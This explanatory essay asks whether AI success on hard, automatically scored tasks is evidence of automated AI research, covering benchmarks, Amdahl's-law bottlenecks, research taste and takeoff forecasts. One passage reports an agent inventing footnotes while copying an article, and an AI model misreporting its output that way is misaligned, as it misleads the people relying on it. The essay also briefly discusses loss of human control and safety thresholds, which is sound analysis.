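# Hard tasks as evidence of automated AI research: difficulty, usefulness and takeoff forecasts

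## What automated AI research means and how it is tested

Automated AI research, also called AI R&D automation, means AI systems doing some or all of the work of AI researchers and engineers. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) include in this any scientific or engineering work that makes AI systems more capable, from collecting data and inventing training methods to designing chips. Their report, *When AI Builds AI*, covers an expert workshop hosted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of automation, from a researcher asking a model for hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers carrying out every stage of research.

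The computer scientist I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that the first machine smarter than people would bring an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. Companies now plan for part of what he described. OpenAI, for example, has announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. AI systems have also set records on difficult research tasks, and many people cite those records as signs that AI can take over AI research. In most of these tasks, a program scores the work and no person has to read it. Whether the records support the conclusion depends on what else research involves, which is easiest to see by following one project from start to finish.

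### One research project, step by step

Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto and three co-authors wanted to build an alarm for one kind of AI model. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave the same problem to an AI system in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), so a detailed written version of it exists.

The models in question make predictions from tables, such as medical or financial records. A user supplies some rows with known answers and some without, and the model fills in the missing answers in one pass, with no further training. The model's accuracy can drop without any visible sign when the new rows stop resembling the old ones, for example because a hospital begins to admit a different kind of patient. The true answers that would reveal the drop often arrive late or never.

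Somebody first had to choose this question over others, judging that clinics and banks are starting to use such models and that older alarms have a flaw. Those alarms react to any change in the data, including harmless ones such as a change of scale, so people learn to ignore them.

The researchers then design an experiment. They decide which signals inside the model might give early warning, and whether to test on real cases of drift or on clean data that they distort on purpose. They also decide which rival methods to compare the new alarm against, and how large an improvement would count as a success.

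Then somebody writes the code and runs it on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Much of this work is setting up and fixing infrastructure. When the AI system attempted the project, four rented machines kept crashing until it traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it.

After the runs, the researcher has to interpret the results. A program can report how well the alarm separated harmful changes from harmless ones, but a poor score may mean that the signal is worthless, the test was too small or the code has a bug. Even if four signals fail, a fifth might still work. The researcher then has to decide whether to run a bigger test, try another signal, reframe the question or drop the project. Most projects repeat this process many times.

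| Step | What a program can score | What needs a person's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Almost nothing | Whether an answer would matter, and to whom |
| Designing the experiment | Whether the plan fits the budget | Whether the data and comparisons could settle the question |
| Writing the code | Whether it runs, passes its tests and runs fast | Whether it does what the idea called for |
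| Running it on chips | Whether the jobs finish, and at what cost | Whether an odd-looking run deserves more time |
| Reading the result | The size of the measured effect | What the effect means and what else could explain it |
| Deciding what to do next | Whether a score fixed in advance went up | Whether to persist, change course or stop |

Researchers made a similar distinction before AI systems could do much of this work. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers, who expected writing prototype code, debugging and monitoring training runs to be easier to automate than high-level planning and analyzing results. High-level planning takes relatively little of a researcher's time, but Owen's summary of the interviews rates it as crucial to a project's productivity. The number of hours AI saves could therefore be a poor measure of how much it speeds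 up research.

### Agents, benchmarks and other tests

A language model by itself only produces text. To attempt a project, it has to be part of an agent, which Owen defines as a system that uses a language model for its reasoning and adds features such as a working memory or tools. The software that supplies those features is called the scaffold. In the main runs by Kirgis and colleagues, a scaffold named OpenClaw gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 a Linux computer, web access, a running account of its remaining time and money, and the ability to delegate tasks to subagents. One subagent acted as a referee and saw only the finished paper. Because a poor scaffold can make a capable model look incapable, the results of such tests reflect both the model and the scaffold.

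Most tests of agents are benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of tasks with a common scoring rule. MLE-bench tests agents on 75 contests from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best predictive model. RE-Bench sets seven research engineering problems and compares agents with human experts under time limits. Both consist of verifiable tasks, whose results a program can score quickly and reliably. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that automatic scoring is objective, repeatable by anyone, and inexpensive on a large scale. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, expresses ability on such tasks as a time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the work takes a skilled human.

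In open-ended research, the researcher must also decide what to try, what would count as an answer and when to stop. People in the field call the judgment behind those decisions research taste. It covers which problems to work on, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Experimental taste is narrower and covers only designing and interpreting experiments for a given problem. In the alarm project, seeing that the alarm was worth building took research taste in the broad sense, and picking test data that could give a clear answer took experimental taste.

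Most benchmarks do not test this judgment. Toner and colleagues arrange the skills of AI research as a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, then conducting experiments, then coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership at the top. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmark for the top two rungs. They explain that useful work is often "messy", with vague instructions, extensive background, other people involved, and success that is hard to measure. Clean tasks are much easier to specify and mark, so benchmarks mostly use those. A realistic test of the top rungs would also need code, data and records of past experiments from a real research group. Companies keep these materials secret, and public ones may already be in a model's training data.

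There are other ways to test an agent. Developers have sent AI-written papers to conferences and workshops for blind peer review. Kirgis and colleagues instead asked researchers who had spent months on a question to grade an agent's attempt at it, a method they call a shadow evaluation. This method allows open-ended questions, but experts need days to review each paper, and the study covered only two. Outsiders can also try to learn how AI companies use their own models. This evidence reflects real work, but as Toner and colleagues point out, it reveals a change only after it has happened, whereas a benchmark may give advance notice.

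All of these methods raise the problem of construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Reliable marking and high difficulty are good qualities in a test, but they do not ensure construct validity. For example, a written driving exam is easy to mark fairly and may be hard, but a perfect score does not show that the candidate can park.

The border between verifiable and open-ended tasks also shifts as models improve. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a LessWrong essay, describes giving the same research-reproduction task to 12 models spanning three years. The earliest models were so far off that a checking program would have had nothing to grade, so the task would have looked unverifiable at the time. A finer measure of partial progress would have shown a steady trend years before the ability seemed to appear. A yes-or-no test of whether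 today's output is useful can miss such a trend.

### The charge and its three versions

Critics of the record-setting results argue that people chose the tasks because a computer can mark them, and that the tasks are hard in ways that are easy to measure. Advancing AI, they argue, also takes skills that are harder to mark. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, argue that in much real research, unlike in these evaluations, success is not immediately clear and progress requires testing hunches, backtracking and considering unconventional approaches. A hard-but-useless task, in this sense, is difficult to complete, but completing it does little to advance AI or gives little evidence of the ability to advance it.

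Critics can mean three different things by this charge, and a reply to one may not answer the others.

They may mean that the output is of no use to anyone. For example, an agent might win a rerun of a data-science contest that closed years ago, when nobody needs another winning entry. This criticism is the easiest to check, because it is false for any result that even one team adopts. But a task with useless output can still be a good test, just as an exam can be good even though nobody needs the students' answers.

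They may grant that the output is useful and object that it helps in the wrong place. An agent makes training code run faster, for example, at a laboratory that is waiting for an idea about what to train. The reasoning behind this bottleneck charge is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. If a share $p$ of the work becomes $s$ times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole becomes

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

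times faster. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that if many stubborn bottlenecks remain, a hundredfold speed-up in the parts that suit AI would bring only a small gain overall. How small depends heavily on $p$. With half the work a hundred times faster, the whole project goes about twice as fast; with nine tenths, about nine times. So the bottleneck charge stands or falls on how much of AI research resists automation, and on whether researchers can rearrange their work to lean on the fast part (the formula assumes that they cannot).

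Critics may instead object to the inference from hard tasks to automated research. Suppose an agent receives a score to raise, starting code and thousands of attempts, and finds an improvement. The result doesn't show whether the agent could have picked the problem or noticed that the score was the wrong one. This is the evidence charge, a complaint about construct validity, and it can hold even if the improvement is valuable and a company uses it immediately. Answering it takes different evidence, for instance that agents that do well on verifiable tasks also do well on open-ended ones.

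Kapoor and Narayanan, who are among the critics, accept that making AI systems faster and cheaper is a verifiable task, that companies have used agents productively for it, and that rapid progress on it will continue. For efficiency work, this largely undercuts the objection that success on verifiable tasks has no practical use. The objection that a test may miss the real bottlenecks in AI research also applies to open-ended tests. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the skills they measured may not lie on the critical path, because AI research might speed up a great deal without an agent completing an open-ended project alone.

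### Why the answer matters

Toner and colleagues give two reasons for concern about automated AI research. As AI takes over more of the research, people may understand and control less of it, and faster progress would leave everyone less time to notice a dangerous capability and respond. How serious these dangers are and how soon they might arrive depend on how much of the research AI can do.

Forecasts of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, depend on assumptions about what automated tasks show. The workshop participants disagreed sharply about this. Some took a growing share of automated tasks as a sign that progress would accelerate. Others replied that the automated tasks are unusually easy to describe and assess, so rapid progress on them only means reaching the next obstacle sooner.

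Company safety rules depend on similar judgments. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published commitments on dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. Under the version in effect since July 2026, as described in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause. Both conditions require interpretation, and much of the evidence is not public. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February 2026 report on the same risk relied substantially on non-public material, including the company's own research tests and an internal survey on the use of its models.

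By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On the same day, November 5, METR published an estimate of how fast the company was moving. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives the headline figure as roughly twice the previous pace on well-defined tasks, and cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. The criticism of the evidence therefore applies directly to a number that could trigger a company's safety commitments.

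Four weeks earlier, a different kind of test had given a much less dramatic result. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two leading models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. The models had to do every step, from the idea to the analysis. The better model's technique achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after an adjustment for slower training.

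## Why a hard task may say little about research progress

Critics of the record-setting results would expect this kind of gap between scored tasks and open ones. Kirgis and colleagues make the argument most directly. They write that most recent work on automated AI research uses verifiable tasks in which an agent has to improve a fixed, narrow metric, and that agents cannot "hill-climb" their way into choosing hypotheses or recognizing that an approach has failed. (To hill-climb is to make small changes one at a time and keep those that raise the score.) The argument is older than their study, and it has no clear originator. Steve Newman, a co-author of the study, emphasized it in April 2025 in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an essay on a forecast of very rapid AI progress. *Benchmarking real work* (2026), a LessWrong post about the same weakness, acknowledges in a note that the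 critique is not new.

AI success on a hard task may be weak evidence of research progress for four reasons. Test builders filter out much of what makes research difficult. Developers then train models on the kind of task that remains. Difficulty for people is a poor guide to difficulty for machines. Finally, the steps that AI does not speed up limit how fast research as a whole can move.

### What the filter removes

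A test of AI research needs tasks that current models mostly fail, because a test that every model passes can't be used to distinguish new models from old ones. The answers must not be in the training data. A program should also be able to mark the attempts, because every new model will need many runs. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a discussion published by the research organization Epoch AI, one speaker says that models may max out a benchmark within a year or two and that some benchmarks now cost millions of dollars to build. Few builders can also afford to pay experts to read every attempt. According to Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), the usual result is a text-only, easily graded task that a human expert can finish in several hours.

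Tasks scored by a program leave out vague goals, because a program cannot mark attempts at them. They also leave out slow feedback, since a run has to end within hours or days, while the worth of a research idea may become clear only months later, in a much larger model. They cannot test the choice of problem either, because the builder has already chosen it by writing the task description.

Spending more care and money on a benchmark does not remove the filter. Hundreds of experts worked on OpenAI's GDPval, a set of realistic tasks from many occupations. Yet Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it soon after its release, while AI's effects on the economy stayed muted. Slow adoption could explain part of that gap. Many benchmarks are built with less care. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on a review that found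 about 39% of language-model benchmarks relied on whatever data was easiest to get, and only about 10% used real-world tasks. Tests of automated AI research started in a similar way. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* described research groups picking tasks piecemeal, based on what intuitively seemed relevant. Two years later, Chan and colleagues found that the tests still mostly covered software engineering.

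The filter matters most for claims about long tasks. *Benchmarking real work* calls tasks "fuzzy" if they are hard to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because the outcome is hard to check. Its author thinks fuzzy tasks are more common in software work that takes people a long time. If so, a benchmark of long but easily marked tasks is unrepresentative of long work, and a model's time horizon on it probably overstates the model's ability to do long work in general.

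The same filter may already be influencing what human researchers study in the natural sciences. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, invoke the McNamara fallacy, in which an institution measures what is easy to measure, disregards the rest, presumes the rest is unimportant and finally declares that it doesn't exist. They cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics under study shrank by 4.6%. Their running example is the search for better solid materials for batteries. An AI system can propose compounds that conduct ions well, but people have to decide whether conductivity matters more than ease of manufacture, and the system takes that choice as given.

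Bisht and colleagues exempt mathematics from their argument because a proof checker can check a proof within seconds. AI research lies somewhere between mathematics and the fields their argument covers. A small training run gives a score quickly, but the score may not hold for a large model, and it cannot show whether the question was worth asking. Better marking programs would solve only part of this. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a shortage of ways to check results accounts for only half of the difficulty of setting research directions. The other half is deciding what to check, which has to happen before a checker is of any use.

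People can get around the filter to some extent by turning an open problem into a scorable one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes an example, in which the problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers, then scored each method by how much of the gap it closed. Agents that devised and tested their own methods closed 97% of the gap, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. Making problems scorable therefore widens the range of work that agents can do, but a person has to supply the judgment at the start, and a method that scores well may still not do what that person wanted.

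Longer tasks also help. *Benchmarking real work* suggests that an agent with an ambitious goal has to set priorities and manage its resources even if the goal is clear, so the final score partly reflects fuzzy skills that nobody scored directly. Longer tasks therefore test much of what the filter removed, though not the choice of goal.

### Training on whatever a program can score

If a program can grade a test, developers can also use it to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Newman therefore suspects that most tasks that suit a benchmark also suit training, and that as a result "we measure AIs on the things they're best at."

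Arvind Narayanan contrasts chess with law in Normal Tech's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026). A chess program can play millions of games and learn immediately who won, but a model cannot write millions of legal arguments and get instant, accurate feedback on which were good. Research ideas are more like legal arguments. The AI researcher Daniel Paleka writes in *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* (2025) that evidence about which ideas were good is sparse and arrives long after somebody had the idea. Developers have tried substitutes for this feedback, such as using models to judge other models' judgments, but *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* rates none of them as nearly as reliable as running code.

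There is less direct evidence than one might expect that models' scorable skills have outpaced their other skills. *Benchmarking real work* calls the claim "common lore" and supports it with impressive results in mathematics and other checkable work, and with anecdotes of models doing worse when people mark the output.

History also gives us reason to doubt that the boundary will last. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, recalls an influential 2013 paper in which Frey and Osborne predicted that computers would be relatively productive where people could specify a problem and measure success. Language models then learned many tasks that nobody had specified in this way. Erdil grants that clear specification may still matter because it makes reinforcement learning easier, but that is only one training method, and developers may find others.

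Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the forecast that Newman criticized, argued that long tasks blur the distinction between what a program can score and what it cannot. The result of a coding project that takes a person months may be easy to check, but the intermediate steps often are not, so a model learning to do such a project gets little more guidance than one learning a vaguer skill. Lifland therefore expects AI to automate coding not much earlier than fuzzier work. Newman took this argument into account in his follow-up, *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), and named the rate of progress on "messy" tasks as one of the main open questions. If Lifland is right, an AI that could reliably finish months-long coding projects would have shown much more than skill at coding.

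A more general reply is that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for those in different categories. If one general ability accounts for most scores, a hard but useless task could measure it about as well as a useful one.

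Some of that agreement arises because models released years apart differ on almost any task, which inflates correlations between benchmarks that span long periods, according to Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated*. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also finds a smaller second dimension, of borderline statistical significance, that seems to combine strength at agentic tasks with weakness at vision and perhaps mathematics.

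The bigger problem is that these comparisons include only benchmarks that a program can score, so their correlations cannot show how well the scores predict work that no program can score. The *ADELE technical blog* similarly criticizes such studies for relying on sets of benchmarks too narrow to represent the full range of cognitive tasks. To settle the matter, researchers would need expert grades on open-ended work from many models, preferably of about the same age.

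Anthropic makes a more modest use of a task whose output nobody needs. It gives each new Claude model the same test, which is to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Anthropic warns that these figures depend heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves and do not represent real-world training gains. It values the test because it allows like-for-like comparisons between models, and between models and people. This is a fair use of the task, and it supports a claim about optimizing code inside a well-defined experiment, but any broader claim has to rest on the correlations.

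### Moravec's paradox

Even if a machine can prove difficult theorems, we can't assume that it can copy a document from one website to another, as we reasonably could with a person. In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility, which is now known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) gives the example that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but didn't match people at picking out every cat in a photograph until the 2010s.

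Copying a document was a problem for the AI agents of early 2026. In February, an Epoch AI writer asked two of them to move a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter platform Substack, part of a publishing routine that takes a person about two hours. One agent scrolled down the page and read the text screenshot by screenshot. The other copied the main text but made up the footnotes. The writer also cites a finding that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures, although they were growing at about the same rate. Newer agents may well manage the job. But if two tasks take a person equally long and one is far harder for an AI, human working time is an unreliable measure of AI ability. *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* (2026) likewise argues that human working time is probably not enough to explain how difficult a task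 is for AI.

Critics can argue that a model's success on a hard task doesn't show that it can do research. A model that beats expert programmers at speeding up code might still be unable to do something that experienced researchers do without much thought, such as noticing when a result looks too clean (an example from Bisht and colleagues).

The paradox is weaker support than it looks, however. Narayanan, who also criticizes the benchmark evidence, points out that nobody has ever tested it. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as playing tic-tac-toe, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. AI researchers mostly ignore both groups because they find them uninteresting. The remaining tasks are hard for one side and easy for the other, so the paradox may result from how researchers select tasks. Narayanan concludes that it cannot predict which problems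 will be easy for AI.

Erdil takes the paradox more seriously and reaches a conclusion that is a problem for the critics. The argument is that evolution has had a very long time to refine perception and movement, while abstract reasoning is recent and people are not especially good at it. One sign of such a recently evolved skill is a large gap between typical and outstanding performers, which research seems to have. Erdil therefore expects AI to automate the abstract reasoning parts of science early, including those of AI research, with a lack of good training data as the main obstacle. If that is right, research taste, like chess, might turn out to be easier to automate than walking. Narayanan finds the evolutionary story dubious, and neither essay tests it directly. So the paradox is a reason not to infer too much from a hard task, but it gives no grounds for thinking that judgment in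 particular will resist automation.

### Amdahl's law and moving bottlenecks

The bottleneck objection is based on Amdahl's law. Suppose AI does 60% of the work in a project ten times faster. The other 40% takes as long as before, so the project takes $0.4+0.06=0.46$ of its former time, a speed-up of about 2.2. Making that 60% instantaneous would raise the speed-up only to 2.5. Doing 90% of the work ten times faster would raise it to about 5.3.

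This is why Newman thinks we should watch the range of tasks that AI accelerates. AI had already sped up some tasks enormously by 2025, but the forecast under discussion assumed that it would eventually speed up research as a whole by factors of hundreds or thousands. Newman imagined 200 activities that go into AI research. If AI gave little help with ten of them, and those ten made up 1% of the work, they would cap the overall speed-up at a factor of 100.

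AI companies have run into smaller versions of the problem. Anthropic reports that as AI wrote more of its code, human review became a new bottleneck. It also reports that its staff now generate far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

The formula treats the amount of work as fixed, and the forecasters objected to that. Suppose carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI does not speed it up. An AI that chose much better experiments could still more than double the rate of progress, because researchers would need fewer experiments for each advance. The arithmetic is sound, but the objection depends on AI having good judgment about experiments. The critics say nobody has shown that ability, and Newman expected it to arrive well after the ability to carry experiments out.

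Ryan Greenblatt also replied to the essay online, pointing out that the forecast's later milestones describe AI that outdoes the best human researchers at whatever would otherwise be the bottleneck. Such AI leaves no slow human step to limit the speedup under Amdahl's law, though it might still have to wait for computing power. In the follow-up, Newman withdrew the objection for the period after each milestone and said that the broader definitions might lengthen the estimated time to reach the milestones. Amdahl's law still applies to AI that does some research tasks very well and others poorly.

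How tightly Amdahl's law limits the speed-up depends on whether people keep working in the same way. A reader's comment on Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, points out that the law usually assumes a fixed division of the work into tasks. In the example above, once AI does 60% of the work ten times faster, the untouched part takes up 87% of the remaining time. Researchers then have a strong reason to rearrange the project, for instance by running ten quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. If this raises the accelerated share of the work from 60% to 90%, the speed-up goes from 2.2 to 5.3 without any improvement in the AI.

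The shift can also expose new obstacles. The Epoch AI writer gives the example of podcast interviews. If AI learns to write better questions in advance, the difficult part becomes asking good follow-up questions during the recording. The writer suspects that new bottlenecks can keep appearing for a surprisingly long time, and that people often cannot identify one until they reach it.

Anthropic's answer to the critics relies largely on running more experiments in place of choosing them well. The company argues that breakthrough ideas arrive years apart and that most progress in between is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. On this view, the pace depends mostly on how many experiments a company can run and how quickly it gets the results. Anthropic adds that even if Claude never acquires good taste, people could spend most of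 their time setting directions, which it estimates is a single-digit percentage of the work. By Amdahl's formula, research could speed up by at most about 11 times if the human share were 9%, and 100 times if it were 1%. Both limits assume that everything else takes no time, which is impossible while experiments have to run on chips.

Newman answered, in the discussion of his essay, that a huge number of fast AI systems that choose experiments poorly might not be worth much. Quantity can replace judgment where there is a good way to pick out the best result, which brings back the problem of scoring. This is possible in much efficiency work, where the faster program is the better one. It is much less clear that it is possible when deciding which line of research to pursue. Each extra trial also uses computing power that another experiment could have used.

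### Speeding up research without doing it alone

Paleka also argues that, even if the critics are right about judgment, a company can speed up research without an autonomous researcher by using AI to shorten the time between a researcher's idea and the result. He accepts that nobody really knows how to train taste or the ability to come up with ideas, and that large research projects contain a lot of "dark matter" that fits into no neat category of task.

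Paleka says an AI can help a researcher by turning instructions into code, working out what the researcher meant, running experiments and fixing minor faults along the way, checking code for suspicious logic, finding anomalies in the data, and raising an alarm when a run goes wrong. These jobs take up a significant part of a researcher's time. Developers don't need a new idea in machine learning to train a model to do them. They can generate many training examples with clear rewards, or record what their own staff type and train the model to imitate it.

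An AI can therefore fail badly at research on its own and still speed up a laboratory. The shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues test a different mechanism, in which researchers hand over whole projects and judge the results. An agent that fails such a test may still be very useful to a researcher who gives it smaller jobs and makes the decisions. Success on verifiable tasks is also more relevant here than the critics sometimes acknowledge, because a program can check much of the work on Paleka's list. This does not answer the evidence charge, since an AI that assists researchers well may still do poor research on its own.

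In a related post, *Four views of AI automation* (2025), Paleka distinguishes between what a model can do alone, how productive a researcher is with its help, how fast a whole laboratory improves, and how fast the economy improves. He considers the laboratory level the most informative because a laboratory knows its own bottlenecks, can train models to relieve them, and benefits directly in its next round of research. When he wrote, there were no public studies at that level.

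The "says nothing" in Paleka's title is too strong. As long as people make the decisions, their time limits the speed-up, and an AI that can do more alone has to wait for them less often. Paleka expects models to make a growing share of a laboratory's decisions, until measuring the model is the same as measuring the laboratory. The closer a company gets to that point, the more a test of autonomous research would reveal about the pace of its research.

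## Which research skills drive AI progress

How much an AI assistant speeds up a laboratory depends on what the researchers there spend their time on and what holds them back. In 2024, Owen interviewed eight researchers and engineers for about an hour each, and they described both in detail. Later studies of how language models became more efficient have provided a check on which skills led to progress.

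### What researchers said about their work

Owen's sample of eight people was small but varied. Four had helped develop large language models at leading companies or in open-source projects, and the others studied architectures, interpretability or ways to improve a model after its main training. Owen sorted their work into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments (which includes most of the coding), running experiments, analyzing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. Researchers move back and forth between these areas. For example, someone testing a new architecture may get a strange result, form a hypothesis about the cause and design a smaller experiment to check it.

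Six of the eight researchers stressed the importance of planning and choosing hypotheses. One explained that if you choose an unimportant topic, the rest of the project will be unimportant too. All eight described engineering and debugging as slow. One estimated that debugging, counted as everything after the code first fails, took about 70% of coding time. Another had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention, a technique that reduces computation by limiting attention to part of a model's input. Those who worked on very large training runs also had to schedule them and keep them running, tasks that those with small experiments barely mentioned.

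All eight researchers expected AI to automate coding and debugging first, but they disagreed about the pace. Two thought that within five years, agents would write and run experiments from a plain-language description, and that this might cover half or more of their own work. Four expected better assistants but little full automation. The remaining two expected only modest help, and one researcher called a productivity gain of 20 to 50% an extremely optimistic upper limit. Anthropic later had difficulty reviewing all its AI-written code, which suggests the optimists were closer to the truth.

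The interviewees also disagreed about whether such automation would be useful. Owen showed them two test tasks then in development. In one, an agent has to add sparse attention to an existing model, train it further and measure its performance. In the other, it has to fix a timing bug in GPU code. Five people thought that an agent that could run well-defined experiments would speed up AI research significantly, and one said it would automate 60% of their time. Three thought it would save very little time, in one case "hours or days in a multi-month project." The two most pessimistic people also doubted that solving the test tasks would change much. Owen suggests that they may have expected the same AI abilities as everyone else but thought them less useful. This is an early form of the hard-but-useless charge, made by people who do the research.

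One of their reasons was that the bug in the test produced a clear error, whereas some of the worst bugs let the code run normally but make the results wrong. One researcher thought that writing the code yourself is part of understanding a new idea, because you see every decision you make and can trace a later failure back to it. Another pointed out that neither task involved building or selecting training data, which takes up a lot of research effort. Later studies suggest that this omission was serious.

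### An inventory of research tasks

Judging how much of AI research a benchmark covers requires a list of what that research consists of. Economists who study automation in the United States usually use O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 occupations and the tasks in each. Its closest match to an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists," which has 15 tasks. One of these, "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software," could describe nearly everything an AI engineer does.

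Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a more detailed list, with more than sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. The category for running things, for example, covers monitoring training runs, keeping chip clusters healthy and keeping released models reliable. Denain, Kwon and Ho compiled the list from earlier studies and their own brainstorming. They split a task whenever AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. They were especially careful to separate tasks that need taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about how well AI can do them. They did not organize the list by stage of training, partly because writing experiment code would have appeared under every stage.

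Each task has a rating from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large chunks of the task under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. The ratings are the researchers' own opinions, which they call quite subjective. They hope the list will help forecasters avoid "streetlighting," or extrapolating from whatever is easiest to measure.

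A complete list would still not show how close AI is to automating research. Counting automated tasks gives monitoring a run the same weight as choosing a research direction, but the 2024 interviews suggest they are far from equally important. Epoch AI also acknowledges that AI systems might not need to do some tasks that humans do, such as writing summary memos, and might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that rising benchmark scores can show that automation is getting closer but might not show how far away it is, partly because benchmarks leave out coordination between projects.

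### Measuring judgment separately

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides the work into just two skills, research taste and implementation (writing code, debugging and running experiments). It cites a 2026 paper by Huang for this division. Jaffe and Sherburn built TasteVal to measure taste in isolation from implementation.

Most benchmarks of AI research give an agent a whole problem and score only the final result. A fast, accurate coder can then make up for a poor choice of experiments, and a bug can hide a good idea. One of Owen's interviewees said users face the same difficulty. If an agent reports that a new architecture didn't work, you can't tell whether the architecture was bad or the agent made a mistake. Measuring experiment selection and coding separately matters for forecasts because the two skills may improve at different speeds.

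Some tests do isolate judgment, but Jaffe and Sherburn see problems with those too. Most are retrospective, asking a model to rank finished papers or checking whether its ideas match papers that later became influential. Another compares a model's choices with experts' preferences, which doesn't show whether the chosen experiment would have worked. In TasteVal, the model under test chooses experiments and a fixed coding agent carries them out, so differences in score should come from judgment. The best model already beats the human experts. *TastyBench*, an early research update on LessWrong, divides Owen's list of tasks similarly, into engineering and everything else.

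In practice, the two skills are harder to separate than this suggests. Researchers get some of their hypotheses from bugs and odd results. The interviewee who insisted on writing the code personally would expect someone who never sees the code to miss these. Separate tests can show which skill an AI lacks, but only a test of the whole project can show whether the skills work together.

### Where past gains came from

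The history of AI is also evidence of how closely scorable tasks resemble research. If models improved mainly through many small, measurable gains, agents that find such gains are doing much of the work that drives progress, and scorable tasks are closer to research than critics say. The critics have a stronger case if progress came from a few rare ideas.

Researchers usually measure this progress as training efficiency, or how much less computing a newer method needs to reach the same performance. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated it from data on past models. Their figures imply a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or nearly threefold a year. They modeled progress as steady improvement over time and found little sign that newer methods changed how quickly performance improves with scale.

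Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the sources of that gain by experiment. They changed one component of a small language model at a time, such as the optimizer, which adjusts the model during training. Most changes improved training efficiency less than twofold. Because the gains overlapped, all the changes together gave a 7.9-fold improvement, not the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate figures. Even after adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain in small models.

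Much of the missing gain appeared when they trained models of different sizes. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The Transformer was 7.9 times more efficient at reaching an easy performance target and 29 times more efficient at reaching a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues then extended the trend to the size of training runs in 2023. On that extrapolation, the switch to Transformers was worth 352-fold. Another 3.7-fold came from the Chinchilla rule, a better way of dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more training text. Everything else contributed 2.6-fold:

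$$352\times 3.7\times 2.6\approx 3{,}400$$

These gains multiply, so researchers compare their shares on a logarithmic scale, where the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of the total.

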